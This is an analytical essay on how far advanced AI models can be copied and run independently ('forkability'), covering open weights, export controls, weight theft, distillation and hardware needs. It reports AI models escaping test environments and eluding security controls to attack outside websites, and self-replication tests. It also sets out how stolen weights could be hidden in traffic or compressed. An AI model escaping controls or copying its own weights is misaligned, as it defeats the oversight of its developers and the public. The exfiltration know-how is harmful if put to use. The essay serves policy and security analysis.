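# Forkability of advanced AI: whether copies can be run independently, and what follows for lone actors and for shared governance

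## What it means to fork an AI

To fork an AI system is to copy it and then run and change the copy independently of whoever made or operates the original. The term comes from software development. Forkability is how much of a system's capability someone can take and use alone, for a given amount of money and time. Developers control their AI systems mostly through their own servers, where they decide who gets access, filter outputs and cut off customers who abuse the service. These controls don't apply to someone who runs their own working copy.

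In June 2026 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made forkability central to an argument about how to avoid an AI catastrophe. He claims that if copies of an advanced AI can run independently, the main danger is a single bad actor who has one, and that if they can't, the danger lies more with whoever governs the shared system.

### Weights, code and hardware

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, plus some code for using them. The architecture is the code that specifies how the weights fit together. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures how far off the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this until the output is good. To run the trained model, inference code loads the weights and computes an output from an input, a process called inference. Inference needs hardware with enough memory for the weights, but a single answer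 takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took.

Some of these parts are much more useful than others to someone who wants a copy. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that training code without weights helps only those who can afford to train the model. For frontier models, the most capable ones existing at the time, they put the computing cost at $10 million to $100 million. Someone with the weights and architecture has nearly everything needed. The missing inference code is easy to write, a chatbot can write it, and it doesn't have to match the developer's. So copying an AI mostly means copying a file of weights, which in 2023 was usually smaller than 256 gigabytes.

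Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to make a model better at particular tasks and to make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model again for other purposes. Seger and colleagues think a graduate-level course in machine learning teaches enough to do this, though experience helps when a training run goes wrong.

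Most users never handle a model's weights. They use a closed model, which is available only through servers run by its developer or a licensed host. Users send requests to those servers, which run the model and return its answers, and other programs can do the same through an API (application programming interface). The developer can log requests and answers, inspect the data that customers submit for fine-tuning, and replace the model overnight. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, and the developer cannot monitor or change the downloaded copies. Nobody can recall the file or force its holders to install a fix, and people who intend to misuse the model have the least reason to install one.

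### Forks in open-source software

Open-source software comes with public source code and a licence that lets anyone modify and redistribute it. Karl Fogel's handbook on running open-source projects defines forkability as anyone's ability to take the code and start a competing project with it (*Chapter 4. Social and Political Infrastructure*). Its section on *Forks* distinguishes two things that programmers call forks. A development fork is a routine working copy that a programmer makes to prepare a change and hand it back. A hard fork, the kind that raises worries about AI, happens when a group breaks away from a project and does not intend to rejoin it.

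Fogel likes forkability because it limits a project leader's power. He compares the leader to a ruler whose subjects could copy her whole territory and move into the copy whenever they pleased. Such a ruler has to compromise, which is why hard forks are rare even though the possibility of one affects every decision. In *Code Forking, Governance, and Sustainability in Open Source Software*, Nyman and Lindman (2013) describe cases where compromise failed. When Sun Microsystems bought the database program MySQL and Oracle then bought Sun, MySQL's original developer took the code and started MariaDB. In 2010, long-time contributors to the office suite OpenOffice left with its code and founded LibreOffice.

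People in the tradition that coined the term see forkability as a safeguard, while Goertzel sees it as a hazard. I think these views conflict less than they seem to.

Goertzel publishes most of his work as open source and says he is generally happy for people to fork it, but he makes an exception for a highly capable AI on its way to superintelligence. Both men describe how a fork moves power away from whoever runs the original, which is good if that leader is the problem but bad if the person leaving is.

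The high failure rate of software forks offers little reassurance about AI, because the analogy doesn't extend to what a fork needs to succeed. According to Fogel, most software forks fail because they don't draw enough developers away from the original. A breakaway group also leaves behind money and hardware, which stay with their owners, and Nyman and Lindman add that it lacks the trademark and the existing users. Someone who wants an AI's help with a single attack doesn't need users or a trademark. A forked program also needs programmers to develop it further, whereas a copied model can do useful work the day it starts running.

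### Goertzel's question and his seven parameters

Goertzel is not a neutral party here, because he is building the kind of system he recommends. The AI Collective (2026), a community of AI builders that partnered with the AGI-26 conference, identifies him as chief executive of SingularityNET, which builds decentralised infrastructure for AI. In an interview with Liron Shapira, he gave 2029 as his date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the breadth of human ability. His own candidate for AGI is Hyperon, a framework that combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary learning. He wants it to run on ASI:Chain, a blockchain-based network with no central owner. He acknowledges that the system's main early contributors will be able to profit from their position for a while.

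He set out the question in reply to two AI companies. Anthropic had called for the option to slow or pause frontier development, and OpenAI for American leadership with defensive abilities growing faster than offensive ones. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, objects that each company has picked a single lever and mistaken it for the whole machine. Whether an open or a closed route is safer depends, in his view, on seven parameters, which he calls hinges:

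- Chokepoint: whether the first AGI will need a giant supercomputer that governments could find and monitor, or could run on ordinary scattered hardware.
- Observability: whether people can tell what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it has rewritten its own code or someone has copied it.
- Takeoff: whether an AI that improves itself gains ability steadily or in a sudden leap, in which case being first could mean controlling the future.
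- Forkability: whether one person or group can peel off a copy and aim it at whatever they want, or the intelligence works only inside the network it grew up in.
- Lead-scaling: whether a large network keeps pulling ahead of any breakaway copy, or a splinter group can get most of the power cheaply.
- Offence–defence: whether an early edge in AI does more for attackers or for defenders, which depends on such things as how fast harm strikes and whether anyone can reverse it.
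- Stewardship: whether those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to deliver it.

He calls forkability "the crux". Ordinary open-weight models fail this test because anyone can download one, fine-tune away its safety training and run the result. He hopes that a copy of his network's code would be worth much less than the live network.

The seven partly depend on one another. If a model runs only on a giant supercomputer, someone who steals its weights but has no such machine can't yet run a fork, so the chokepoint partly determines forkability. Lead-scaling affects how long a fork stays dangerous relative to everything around it.

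### A measure of forkability

Goertzel's *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* treats forkability as a quantity, because a yes-or-no answer about copying is too crude. For an attacker with budget B and time horizon T, the forkability of a live system W is the highest score on a set of dangerous tasks that the attacker could achieve with anything runnable they extract from W or reconstruct. Candidates include public code, snapshots of W's knowledge, a captured subset of its machines, and a trained imitation.

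Goertzel gives the definition in words that translate into the following notation, which is a reconstruction and not his own formula. Let R(W, B, T) be the set of things the attacker can extract or rebuild, and let Cap(E) be the capability of one such thing, E, on the dangerous tasks. Then:

Fork(W; B, T) = max { Cap(E) : E ∈ R(W, B, T) }

The safety condition, reconstructed in the same way, is:

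Fork(W; B, T) < θ

Here θ is the catastrophe threshold, the level of capability at which a detached copy could help cause mass harm. The condition does not include Cap(W), the capability of the whole system. Cap(W) may be far above θ, as long as the capability of everything an attacker can carry away is below it. This makes the proposal attractive, because it would allow a very powerful AI to exist without anyone being able to take it for themselves.

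Cap(E) is a better guide to danger if it measures the dangerous task a copy does best rather than an average over many such tasks. With an average, a copy that is excellent at one task and hopeless at most others could pass as safe. Goertzel worries about an attacker who needs only a temporary edge in a single field, such as engineered biology.

### Three cases

If a model can be downloaded, the attacker's set R contains the entire model, so for anyone who can pay for the hardware, Fork(W) is at least as high as the model's own capability. It can be higher, because safeguards lower the released model's performance on the dangerous tasks that the measure covers, and an attacker can try to remove them. Seger and colleagues report that deleting one line of code disables the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and that fine-tuning can leave a model more dangerous than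 it was before its developer applied any safety measures.

An ordinary customer who uses a closed model through an API receives answers but no weights, and has nothing left to run when the account closes. The model is still somewhat forkable. An attacker can collect a large number of answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation, or can try to steal the weights. The weights may also leak. Meta at first gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers it approved case by case, but a week later they were on the public internet. The leak raised LLaMA's forkability from modest to nearly total, though the model itself hadn't changed.

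Even without a leak, an attacker may rebuild the system, and this gets cheaper over time. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest language model of mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that by September 2022 an equally powerful model was theoretically available for $450,000. Someone with half a million dollars who couldn't build a system in six months may therefore be able to build it in two years.

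The third case is a network in which each member's machine holds one part of the model, called a shard. If the model is split evenly across a hundred machines, a member who copies her own shard has one per cent of the numbers and probably close to none of the capability, since every answer also has to pass through the other ninety-nine. But R also includes whatever a coalition of members could assemble. If every shard is stored in readable form, an attacker who bribes or hacks all hundred holders gets the complete model. If the network keeps spare copies for reliability, the attacker can target the most vulnerable holder of each shard. Forkability therefore stays low as the attacker's budget grows, then jumps when the coalition is complete. Goertzel wants to prevent that jump with cryptography, so that the most sensitive part of the system never exists in readable form on any machine. He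 concedes that one careless debugging log could undo the scheme, and that a young network would not yet have the protection.

### Openness, misuse and self-copying

An AI can be forkable without being open, or open without being easy to fork. Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, came with a licence that restricted very large companies and barred anyone from using its outputs to train other language models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected to Meta calling it open source. A criminal who has the weights can still ignore the licence and fork the model. A developer can also publish all its code but withhold the weights, which leaves the project fairly open but hard to fork for anyone who can't afford the training. Goertzel's planned network would have open code and open membership and, if it works, would still be hard to fork.

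Misuse is also separate from forking. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has a fork but isn't misusing it. A customer can misuse a closed model without forking it, for example by tricking it into helping with a crime. Goertzel acknowledges this limit of his own proposal with the slogan "Non-forkability is not non-abusability", since authorised users of an unforkable system can still ask it for something terrible.

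An AI could also copy itself. Seger and colleagues list a model that exfiltrates its own weights among the more speculative dangers. The technical result could be just like a fork, with a copy running where the developer can't reach it, but no human attacker with a budget would be needed. An AI may have far better access to the machines it runs on than any outsider has, so a low forkability score against outsiders is weak evidence about this risk.

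### The claim in four premises

Goertzel doesn't present his claim as a formal argument. Reconstructed as one, it needs four premises:

1. One can rank AI systems by how forkable they are.
2. Where copies run freely, the worst person holding one sets the level of risk.
3. Where nobody can take a copy, the governance of the shared system sets it.
4. A design that is hard to fork costs little capability.

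The middle two together make up the claim itself. Goertzel's recommendation depends on the fourth, because if hard-to-fork systems were much weaker, people would build and use easily forked ones instead. He states that if some hard-to-fork way of running the system comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable capability, then choosing it gives up at most ε of capability. That is true by definition, so the open question is whether such a way exists.

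The first premise mostly holds, but no single ranking of forkability fits every purpose. In an invented example, dangerous capability runs from 0 to 100, and the catastrophe threshold is 70. An open-weight model scores 50 and a closed model scores 90. An attacker with $10,000 can get 50 from the open model but only a crude imitation worth 30 from the closed one. An attacker with $50 million can get perhaps 55 from the open model after some fine-tuning, and 85 from the closed one through serious distillation or an insider's help. The open model is therefore more forkable for the first attacker, while the closed model is more forkable for the second, and only the second attacker's fork of the closed model crosses the threshold.

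The definition also has a flaw. If the attacker's set includes anything runnable, the $10,000 attacker facing the closed model can download the open one instead, and the closed model's forkability becomes 50 rather than 30. Under the literal definition, no system can score lower than the best freely available model. Once some open-weight model passes the catastrophe threshold, every system fails the safety condition, however well its builders protect it. A fairer measure of a particular design would subtract what the attacker could have had without it, but the literal definition is still the right one for judging how much danger the attacker poses.

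Forkability is harder to measure than to define because the score is a maximum over all possible attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. A team that succeeds in extracting a system has established a lower bound on its forkability. A team that fails has learned something about its own methods, but much less about those of the next attacker. It is therefore much easier to show that a system is easy to fork than to show that it is hard to fork, which is what Goertzel's design needs.

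Comparing the forkability of systems still makes sense once the attacker, the tasks and the date are fixed, and some comparisons hold for almost any choice of these. For example, a publicly downloadable model is more forkable than the same model behind a well-guarded API. But the either/or in Goertzel's question is less clean, because one system can pose both of his dangers at once. A closed frontier model may be one that a lone actor cannot fork but a foreign intelligence service can, while its developer decides what everyone else may do with it.

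## How a copy is obtained

Someone can get a copy of an advanced AI by downloading a model that its developer has published, stealing the weights of a private model, or training an imitation on a private model's answers. A person acting alone will nearly always rely on developers publishing their models. But a copy that a company or a state steals or trains can later end up on the public internet, where that person can download it.

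### Publication: Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). The Wire China (2026) reported that within a day it had taken first place on a widely watched ranking for web-interface coding. It displaced Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced model from the American company Anthropic. K3 came fourth worldwide on a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* put it a little behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

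For eleven days, people could use Moonshot's K3 but not download it. Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, and SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, gives that day as the release date. K3 became much more forkable that day, much as LLaMA had after its leak, at least for anyone who could pay for the servers.

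K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment it processes. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives the number as 104 billion. This design reduces computing but not the size of the download, because different inputs use different parameters.

The Atlantic Council notes that since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese companies. Whether people can keep downloading near-frontier AI therefore depends, for now, on a few companies in one country and on what their government allows.

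### Why nobody can recall a release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models have "no undo button". Anyone who downloads a model has a complete copy and can make more without asking anyone. A hosting site can delete its page for the model, but it can't delete the files on other people's disks, and it has no record of where those people sent them.

Licences don't reliably control how copies are used. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used them. A company can sue a business that breaks its terms, if it finds out, but it has little power to enforce them against a foreign army.

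The developer of a closed model, by contrast, can withdraw it from every user, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The law and security publication Lawfare describes the licence requirement as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips that train it. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5.

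The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the weights of its model GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them. No government could switch GLM-5.2 off the way Washington in effect switched off Fable 5. The day after that release, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model it had built on Qwen, the open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adaptations like Rio's make recall harder still because people release them as new files under new names, so a government that wanted to remove the original would have to find the adapted versions too.

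### Where export controls can still act

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once they publish. American law has mostly left published weights uncontrolled. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted any model whose weights were already public. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the Commerce Department's reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, which makes sense because guarding a model achieves little when people can download a better one for free. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

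An effective control has to apply before the developer publishes the model, as China has proposed, or before the developer trains it, as the United States is attempting.

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. As ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains, a developer would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions:

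- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on public measures such as performance, usage, safety or training efficiency.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the computing threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four Chinese models, including K3, had crossed the size threshold. The top-ten condition could apply to many more, because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count, and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough.

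*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, explains that under the draft, foreign customers could keep using covered models through websites, apps and APIs, but transferring the weights abroad or installing the model on overseas servers would count as an export. The draft therefore restricts foreigners' ability to fork a model but not the model's capability. The official justification is close to the first half of Goertzel's claim. According to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson warned of what "non-state actors or malicious entities" could do with such technology.

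The draft rule does not cover the K3 weights in circulation, because it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk points out that this exemption perversely gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the final rule arrives.

The American approach is to restrict access to computing hardware. Since 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule has required licences for overseas data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing, starting at roughly the equivalent of 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times, cites a person with knowledge of Moonshot's operations as saying that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses overseas computing entirely. Its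 next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive around the middle of 2027. A rule like this delays the next strong open model, which has some value, but it doesn't take K3 away from anyone who already has it.

### Whether Chinese developers will go on publishing

Chinese companies and their government have had good reasons to publish model weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as a response to China's shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that this shortage leaves the country about two years behind the United States. Publishing weights also gives Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. According to ChinaTalk, it has also won Chinese firms trust and users abroad, though it has lost them some revenue. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to seize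 a "historic opportunity" to encourage open source.

But nine days before Xi's speech, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a later CNAS commentary, treats the October draft as a sign that Beijing may be moving away from its long support for open weights. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke is less alarmed, arguing in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

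The first weeks under the new system fit her reading. Companies have had to register covered exports since 16 October, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), lists the licensing of model weights abroad among them. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes an account linked to state television as saying that companies can continue commercialising "as usual". The ministry has also promised automatic licences for open-source work. These promises aren't law yet, since the restrictions themselves were still a draft when the law firm wrote in mid-November.

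Companies have changed how they release models faster than the law has changed. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba unveiled its newest flagship Qwen model in November without releasing the weights. In July it had said that another top model, Qwen3.8-Max, would be open-weight. Tencent removed some hacking-related abilities from its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems.

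Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to settle on a tiered system in which developers can publish basic models freely, frontier models must undergo a security review, and the most sensitive models are confined to China. If they are right, strong Chinese models will keep appearing as downloads, but the very best may not, and some will come with particular skills removed. That would be a change from July 2026, when K3's weights came out within two weeks of its launch. The change would also be fragile, because the frontier stays closed only if every leading developer withholds its weights.

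### Stealing the file

To steal a closed model, a thief has to get a very large file off the developer's machines. K3 gives a sense of how large, because its details are public. SemiAnalysis lists its weights in a 4-bit format, so the file comes to roughly:

2.8 × 10¹² parameters × 4 bits = 1.12 × 10¹³ bits = 1.4 terabytes

A line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second would move the 1,400-gigabyte file in about 3.1 hours. The actual time would be slightly longer because the format also stores some scaling factors. Most models in 2023 were smaller than 256 gigabytes. This file is more than five times that size, but it still fits on one portable drive.

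The size of the weights gives the defender an advantage. Answers to customers are tiny by comparison, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights without disrupting the service much. Stealing the weights takes 13 days at 10 megabits per second and 130 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives security staff far longer to notice the theft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun using limits of this kind.

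The limits have to apply to small groups of machines, because a thief could hide a copy within the company's total traffic. A 700-word answer takes up about 4 kilobytes, so a service that sends a billion of them a day sends 4 terabytes. A thief could hide a 1.4-terabyte copy in that traffic by sending it over a week or two. Traffic limits also don't stop an employee from leaving with a copy on a drive. And a thief can shrink the file before sending it by storing each parameter less precisely, though this makes the copy somewhat worse.

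How much protection model weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
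| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These levels can be used in Goertzel's measure of forkability, because each row of the table gives a value for the attacker's budget B and time horizon T. If a developer has reached only level 3, its weights should be safe from an attacker with a million dollars and a few months, but perhaps not from one with ten million and a year. If the richer attacker succeeds, forkability jumps to the model's full capability, because a stolen file works as well as the original. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024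 that level 5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would take help from governments.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level the leading developers have reached, because the developers describe their defences in general terms. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, and it did not claim it could stop the most sophisticated states. Ding and Anderson recount that in the summer of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI reported incidents in which their own models eluded security controls and attacked outside websites. Those incidents are not evidence that weights got out, but they give some reason to doubt that developers control the traffic leaving their systems. Stopping unauthorised traffic is a large part of protecting the weights.

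The best-documented leaks of model weights, including that of LLaMA in 2023, came through people with legitimate access. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. No leading American developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a flagship model's weights. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because a state that stole the weights would keep quiet and the victim might not know.

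Somewhat better evidence comes from Anthropic's claim that Chinese companies have queried its models through thousands of fake accounts. A company that already had the weights could run the model on its own machines and wouldn't need the accounts.

### Imitation by distillation

Distillation doesn't require the weights at all. The imitator collects answers from the stronger model, called the teacher, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on them. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the training works token by token. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

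L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. If p is 0.5, the token adds 0.69 to L. If training raises p to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, including on new prompts that resemble the training prompts.

A developer who distils its own model can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the chosen tokens, which carry less information. This is one reason imitators want reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its final answer. If the teacher answers a hard question with only a number, the student learns little about how to solve the next one, whereas two pages of working would show it the steps.

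The copy is imperfect because the student learns only what the prompts bring out and has to build on whatever ability it already had. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made the same distinction in written comments to the US broadcaster Voice of America. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that he thinks blocking distillation mainly hurts post-training, the later stage that refines how a model does particular tasks. Pretraining, the first and much larger stage, builds the model's basic abilities and needs huge amounts of computing, which another model's answers can't replace.

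Experiments in copying a model by training on its outputs have had both very poor and very good results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the imitations' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but the imitations had mostly picked up its style. On tests of ability, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily.

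DeepSeek did far better in January 2025, when it distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, scored 47%. So a capable smaller model trained on a larger model's full working can recover most of the larger model's skill in a narrow field where answers are easy to check. The same may not hold for other skills, or for an outsider who has to get past the larger model's defences.

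### The allegations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* (2026). The exchanges concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Just Security reports that OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got round OpenAI's access restrictions.

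None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger numbers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost 3 million a day, and said that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning traces to train several versions of Qwen. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million to Zhipu. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed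 some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers to them as Kimi's.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has called for a crackdown on distillation, so it isn't a neutral source, but its claims have some official support. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's September report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024.

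Part of the dispute is whether distillation is wrong at all. Nearly 150 companies signed a letter that calls it ordinary practice, and Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that OpenAI signed it despite its own complaint against DeepSeek. Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate and widely used, and distils its own models, but it objects to competitors using the method to take another company's abilities without permission.

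### How much ability passes across

Anthropic's figures count exchanges, not how much capability K3 gained from them. Moonshot could have collected all 23 million and still be right that K3 owes most of its improvement to a new architecture. Since K3 launched in mid-July, much of the data from May to July probably came too late for its pretraining, though it could have helped with the final stages of training.

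The strongest evidence that distillation helps developers is that two of them reportedly slowed down after losing access to Claude and ChatGPT. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One source in a Reuters investigation, carried by The Business Times, blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. Another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

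This evidence is limited because the sources are anonymous and the new American computing rule arrived in the same month, making the two causes hard to separate. The delays also reflect speed, not what fraction of Claude's ability ended up in GLM or Kimi. My best guess is that distillation has saved Chinese developers months of work on skills such as coding and reasoning, but could not have produced K3 without Moonshot's own strong base model.

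Moonshot's switch to other teacher models also shows how little one developer can do alone to stop imitators. Infobae reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because the model's defences were too strong, and went back to an older Claude model. An imitator can keep switching models until it finds a capable one that is poorly guarded.

Distillation on this scale is far beyond the means of most lone actors. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 1,000 tokens at $50 per million, the price Exame gives for Fable, the answers alone would have cost about $7.5 million, before any spending on a base model and the computers to train it. But if a company does the distilling and publishes the student model, a lone actor can download some of a closed American model's ability without paying any of this, even though the closed model's own weights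 never left its developer.

### An AI that copies itself

A model could also copy itself without a human thief. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on component skills they would need to replicate themselves. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success on some of these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in about two years. The tests were run in controlled, simplified settings, and AISI thought the models unlikely to succeed under real conditions. According to Ding and Anderson, K3 broke out of one of AISI's testing environments in 2026, though it didn't go on to attack other companies' websites. Escaping a test is a long way from replication, which would also require the model to get its weights onto suitable servers and keep them running. With a closed model, getting the weights out may be the hardest part. K3's weights are already on the public internet,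 so a copy of K3 trying to spread would mainly need to find hardware.

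## What it takes to run a copy

To run a model, someone has to load its weights into the memory of machines fast enough to use them. For a large model, that usually means machines with accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). Memory is normally the first obstacle, because a model that doesn't fit in the available chips' memory runs very slowly or not at all, however fast the chips are.

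### The memory calculation

A rough estimate takes one line:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter. An Nvidia H100 accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3 needs at least 18 H100s to hold the weights, not counting working memory.

The real figure is higher. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports that the files came to 1.56 terabytes when the cloud company ran K3 on 28 July, the day after its release. A breakdown by the chipmaker AMD (2026) accounts for the difference. Most of the model is in the 4-bit format and takes up 1,446 gigabytes, including its scaling factors. The rest is in a 16-bit format and adds about 114 gigabytes. That raises the minimum to 20 cards of 80 gigabytes.

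Hyperstack used 32 H100s because its software splits every layer of the model equally across the cards, and K3's dimensions divide evenly by 16 or 32 but by no number in between. With 16 cards, each card's share of the model would be too big for an H100.

Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch notes of a widely used inference program, gives the minimum as eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, eight of AMD's MI355X or sixteen of Nvidia's older B200. NVIDIA (2026) lists its Blackwell generation as the supported hardware and tested K3 on eight GB300s. Hyperstack's run shows that K3 also works on H100s, which aren't on NVIDIA's list.

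Working memory holds what the model has computed about the text so far, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new word. AMD estimates that a text of about a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, needs 15.5 gigabytes on each of eight chips. Nearly all of that comes from 24 of K3's 93 layers, which store 576 numbers for every token:

1,048,576 tokens × 576 numbers × 1 byte × 24 layers = 14.5 gigabytes

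Most of the other layers keep a summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. If all 93 layers stored a record of every token, the figure would be about 56 gigabytes per chip, and long texts would need far more hardware.

### Reduced precision

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per parameter and then store it with fewer, a step called quantisation. At 16 bits, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and need 70 H100s. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits makes a model less accurate, because 4 bits can represent only 16 values. The 4-bit format reduces the loss of accuracy by giving each small block of parameters its own scaling factor.

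Moonshot AI also trained K3 with the rounding from the first stage of fine-tuning, so the model learned weights that work well at 4 bits. People who download K3 therefore get the version that Moonshot tested.

H100s have no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so Hyperstack's software expands each block of weights to 16 bits during the calculation and then discards the expanded copy. This takes more time but no extra memory, so someone who can't get the newest chips can still run a model designed for those chips.

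### A model that fits on one graphics card

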